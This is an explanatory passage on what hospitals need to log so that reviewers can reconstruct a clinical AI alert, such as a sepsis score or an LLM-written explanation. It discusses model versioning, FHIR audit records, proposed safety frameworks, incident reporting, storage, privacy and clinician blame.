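*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a shorter record containing the system and its version, the clinically relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation if the output materially affects care. Its stated aim is "reconstructability, not indiscriminate defensive documentation." That is sensible, but reviewers might not be able to tell from the shorter record that the blood pressure reading had arrived late. Software can collect most of the longer list automatically, so the extra fields need not add to the doctor's typing.

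### A corrected result and a new model

Suppose that the hospital kept only the patient's number and the score of 64. To find out what caused the alert, the reviewers have to run the model again on his record. But the record now contains the corrected lactate, and the hospital replaced the model three weeks after the alert. Depending on which lactate value and which model they use, they could get any of these scores:

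| | Lactate 1.9 | Lactate 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use that night | 64 | 78 |
| Model in use now | 51 | 64 |

With the current record and the current model, the reviewers get 64, which matches the stored score only because the two changes have cancelled each other out. They may wrongly conclude that they have reproduced the alert and that a lactate of 4.1 helped to cause it. Such a match would be unusual, but more dangerous than a mismatch because the reviewers would have no reason to look further. If the new score had been 70, they would at least have known that something had changed, though not whether it was the data or the model.

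The reviewers could also go wrong by correcting only one of the two. If they found the original lactate but used the new model, they would get 51, below the threshold, and might decide the alert was a false alarm.

Running the old model on the saved inputs gives 64 for the right reason. The rerun also tests the log, because a different result would mean something was missing from it. The supplier's version number may not identify a locally trained model such as Epic's second sepsis model, so a hospital would need to keep a copy of the model it ran.

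### Why a language model may give a different answer

A sepsis score is ordinary arithmetic, so the same inputs and model should produce the same number. An LLM-written explanation below the score is harder to reproduce. Gigiu (2025) warns in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that LLMs may produce different outputs across runs or software versions.

An LLM calculates the probability of many candidates for each piece of text. Many systems then choose partly at random, so the same notes can produce different sentences. Engineers can make the software always choose the most likely candidate, but even this doesn't guarantee the same text. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the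 two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but an LLM adds a huge number of values on many processors at once, and the order can depend on what else the machine is doing. If two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice.

The hospital has to store the sentence the doctor read, because rerunning the LLM may produce a different one. Suppose the reviewers rerun it on the two saved notes and get "Possible bowel leak: fever and fast breathing after surgery." They would think the doctor had dismissed a warning about a leak, when she had read that the surgeon saw no sign of one. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model, in which case nobody can rerun it.

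Asking the LLM today why it wrote the sentence would only produce a new explanation, since it has no memory of that night. Like AI Consult's reasons, the stored sentence shows what the doctor could read, but not what caused the model to write it.

Rerunning the model can still show how much its output varies. If the hospital runs it 100 times on the saved notes and 95 of the sentences mention the surgeon's reassurance, the one the doctor saw was typical, and the instructions probably need rewriting. If only 40 mention it, two doctors with identical patients could get quite different messages, which is itself a safety problem.

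### How FHIR records origin and access

Hospitals need a common format for these records, because one alert may involve software from several companies. The main candidate is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's standard for exchanging health data. It has a Provenance record for where a piece of data came from and an AuditEvent record for who did what with it.

HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, from a draft of the next FHIR release, describes a record of "who, what, where, when, and why". When the doctor opened the lactate result, the software could have created an AuditEvent with her name, the time, the patient and a link to the result. HL7 advises that such links point to a specific version of the data. If the hospital's system keeps old versions, the reviewers could follow the link to the 1.9 she saw instead of the later 4.1. HL7 also expects the application and the server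 to record the same event separately, because a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a fault.

Most fields in an AuditEvent are optional. It must give the time the software recorded the event, but it can omit the time the event happened, which can matter if a phone loses its connection and sends its records later. The standard has no dedicated fields for a score, a threshold, a picture of the screen or a reason for dismissing an alert. A hospital can add these details as name-value pairs, but another hospital may choose different names, and software that compares their records would have to translate between them.

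Provenance covers how data came to be in their current state. HL7 is extending it to AI in *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a trial guide that still changes regularly. Any data that AI has produced or altered must carry a short label, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). A full Provenance record is optional, and can include the model's name and version, its instructions, the patient data and guidelines it received, and any person who checked the result. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025) suggests that the label could also help developers choose data for training future models.

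The label would partly solve a problem with checkers like VeriFact, which can't detect when an LLM drafted an old discharge summary. But it doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the text. HL7 also relies on the system that produces the data to label its use of AI, so a missing label may only mean that a developer didn't add one. Similarly, according to the guide, AI may have been involved even if a search finds no Provenance records.

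For the 02:10 alert, Provenance could hold much of what went into the LLM's sentence, and AuditEvent could record that the doctor opened the lactate result. Neither the guide nor the basic AuditEvent record specifies how to store the threshold, the screen or the dismissal. The guide is also about health data, and an alert that disappears when dismissed may leave no data to label. More specialised formats may fill these gaps, such as HL7 Austria's *EU_AIAuditEvent* (2026), a draft version of AuditEvent for recording when an AI system runs.

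### A safety framework for the NHS

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, recently proposed the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) to make AI systems easier to audit in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what people have done about it, and a safety case, which gives the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards assume that software behaves predictably, and they don't specify what evidence an AI developer should provide about how a model reaches its outputs.

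The ECSF adds such evidence to existing documents at five points: when the developer looks for hazards, tests the model, evaluates it with clinicians, justifies its release, and monitors it in use. Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated sepsis model. An analysis with SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developer records this in the hazard log as a risk of missing unusual cases and retrains the model. In a new analysis, the weighting appears better balanced, and the developer adds this analysis to the safety case. After release, the developer regularly checks whether the importance of each input is changing.

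The example gives no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining, so a reader can't tell whether the second model would miss fewer patients. A balanced list of inputs doesn't show that it would, because age may be a good predictor in some hospitals. Gigiu accepts that explanations can be unstable and should support other safety tests, not replace them.

The ECSF would help an NHS hospital examine a model, but it wouldn't be enough for the reviewers to answer their question about the 02:10 alert. It doesn't list what to save for each alert, and its evidence is mostly about the model in general. Its most useful recommendations for the reviewers are to link each explanation to the exact model or data behind it, and to keep every version of an LLM's instructions. It also proposes simple explanations for clinicians and detailed audit trails for safety officers, so a list like the one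 above wouldn't appear on the doctor's screen.

### A framework for source-verified advice

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, by Alu and Oluwadare (2026), describes something closer to a log of individual decisions. In their design, a clinician asks a question, the software searches a curated library of guidelines and research, and an LLM writes an answer with a source for each claim. A second AI checks that the sources support the answer. The system then logs the time, the user, the question, the patient data it used, the sources it found, the steps of its reasoning and an identifier for the answer.

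The log also records every change to the library, so a reviewer could see which edition of a guideline was available on the night in question. But the sample log entry has no field for the model version, a threshold, what the screen showed or how the clinician responded. Reviewers of the 02:10 alert could learn which sources the software had used, but not what the doctor saw or did.

The design stores patient data in the log only as hashes, which are codes that software calculates from the data. Anyone who has the original data can repeat the calculation and check that the hashes match, but nobody can reverse it to recover the data. In the 02:10 case, reviewers could tell from the hash that the software had not read a lactate of 4.1. They could find the value it had read only if the hospital's own database had kept it.

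They could also guess the lactate value if the software had hashed it on its own. There are only 200 possible values between 0.1 and 20.0 to one decimal place, so a laptop could try them all almost instantly and find that 1.9 matches. An intruder could do the same, so simple hashes of short values protect patients' privacy poorly. Including a key in the calculation would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret.

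Alu and Oluwadare propose storing the hashes in a ledger shared among authorised institutions, so that nobody could change an entry unnoticed. This would guard against a hospital altering its records after harming a patient, but it wouldn't help if the software had recorded too little. They also expect anyone replaying the log to see exactly how the AI combined the facts, which is too optimistic if the log relies on an LLM's written reasoning.

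The paper's worked example is also about sepsis. A doctor asks about fluids for a patient with low blood pressure, and the software recommends 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, citing the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline. The sample screen labels this a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The guideline rates the recommendation as weak, so the screen overstates its strength, the same kind of error Zhang and colleagues found in LLMs' answers. The proposed log would keep the retrieved passage, so a reviewer could find the mistake.

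Nobody has tested either framework. Gigiu's sepsis model is an illustration, and the next step is to build a prototype. Alu and Oluwadare expect their ledger to respond in under a second, but they haven't built their system either. They plan to test citation accuracy, then compare the system with an ordinary citation tool and with no AI in a study of 50 to 60 clinicians, and finally look at the quality of decisions. None of these studies would test whether anyone can reconstruct a decision from the log.

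A hospital could test fairly cheaply whether its logs are enough to reconstruct an alert. It could save screenshots of 30 alerts, wait until some results and software had changed, and ask reviewers to work out from the logs alone what each screen had displayed. It would then compare their answers with the screenshots.

### Who looks at the logs

A log does little good if nobody reads it until a patient is harmed. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal process for clinicians to keep overseeing the software afterwards. This is weak evidence, because Yesil's short blog post does not name the review or its authors. The post's claim that human oversight "vanishes" also goes too far, because a hospital may oversee its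 software without describing this in a research paper.

Broader figures suggest that the gap is only partial. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those had no continuous check for drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance. Monitoring can also mean that an engineer checks accuracy figures while no clinician reviews individual alerts. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist for NHS hospitals based on recurring problems, including monitoring, in real AI projects, mainly the introduction of software that detects fractures.

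Hospitals can also learn from one another's mistakes. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972, and in 2026 it added a way to report AI errors. Clinicians and hospitals can report errors confidentially, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and may warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

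ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because it counted people rather than outputs and the group was small. The 35% who were unsure may be the most interesting result, since even people responsible for safety often couldn't tell whether they had seen an error.

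Voluntary reports have a similar weakness. If ECRI receives 40 reports about a sepsis alert, it can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many alerts appeared, and it won't hear about errors that nobody noticed. A hospital could count the alerts from its own logs. Staff could also review 50 randomly chosen alerts a month, including some for patients who did well, and would probably find errors that no one had reported. They would also learn how often sensible doctors dismiss alerts like the one at 02:10, which would make it easier to judge that dismissal fairly.

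### Storage, privacy and blame

Storage is probably the easiest part of keeping these records. If a hospital issues 500 alerts a day and keeps 300 kilobytes for each, enough for a compressed picture of the screen and several pages of notes, it needs about 55 gigabytes a year. If it also recalculates a score for 500 patients every 15 minutes and keeps 5 kilobytes each time, it needs another 88 gigabytes a year. A year of these records would fit on an ordinary laptop. It is harder to keep old models in working order for years and to persuade several suppliers to record the same events in the same way.

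Privacy is a more serious concern, because the audit trail duplicates some of the most sensitive parts of the patient record. It may also contain mistakes that the hospital has since corrected, such as a lactate result from another patient. HL7 recommends tight control over who can read AuditEvent records, and would mask some of the content before showing them to patients. The hospital also has to decide when to delete the records. Keeping them for only the AI Act's six-month minimum would be long enough for a review after six weeks, but not for a lawsuit two years later.

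If a hospital logs what clinicians open, they may also worry that it will use the log against them. There is little direct evidence on this, but related findings make the worry plausible. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were unsure whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would be responsible if an AI-influenced decision harmed a patient, and some of their concerns were about legal exposure. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* reports ECRI's warning that a culture of blame can discourage healthcare workers from reporting safety problems.

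A log of opened evidence is also easy to misread. The doctor in the 02:10 case didn't open the surgeon's note, but she may have discussed the patient with the surgeon that evening. She opened the lactate result for six seconds, which is long enough to read a number but doesn't prove that she thought about it. If the hospital disciplined doctors for leaving evidence unopened, they would learn to open every panel and close it again, making the log less useful for judging what they had considered. Similarly, a clinician at Penda could clear an alert by typing "neck soft" without examining the child.

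Hospitals can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who may use the logs and for what. Safety staff might see names only when they need to interview someone, and managers might see only ward totals. Doctors should be able to read their own entries and add what the software couldn't record, such as a phone call or a bedside visit. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* reports that ECRI recommends a "just culture", in which staff can raise problems with AI and the organisation takes those problems seriously. Staff should also know that a court could still demand the logs.

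The reviewers also need to examine decisions made by people other than the doctor. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that responsibility for choosing, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear, and proposes assigning these duties at each stage, along with procedures for investigating incidents and informing patients. By 02:10, someone else had already chosen the threshold, approved a screen that could show a four-hour-old blood pressure, and allowed an LLM to put a surgeon's reassurance beside a sepsis warning. A log of only the doctor's clicks would make her the easiest person to blame, whereas the fuller log would show that the lactate on her screen was normal.
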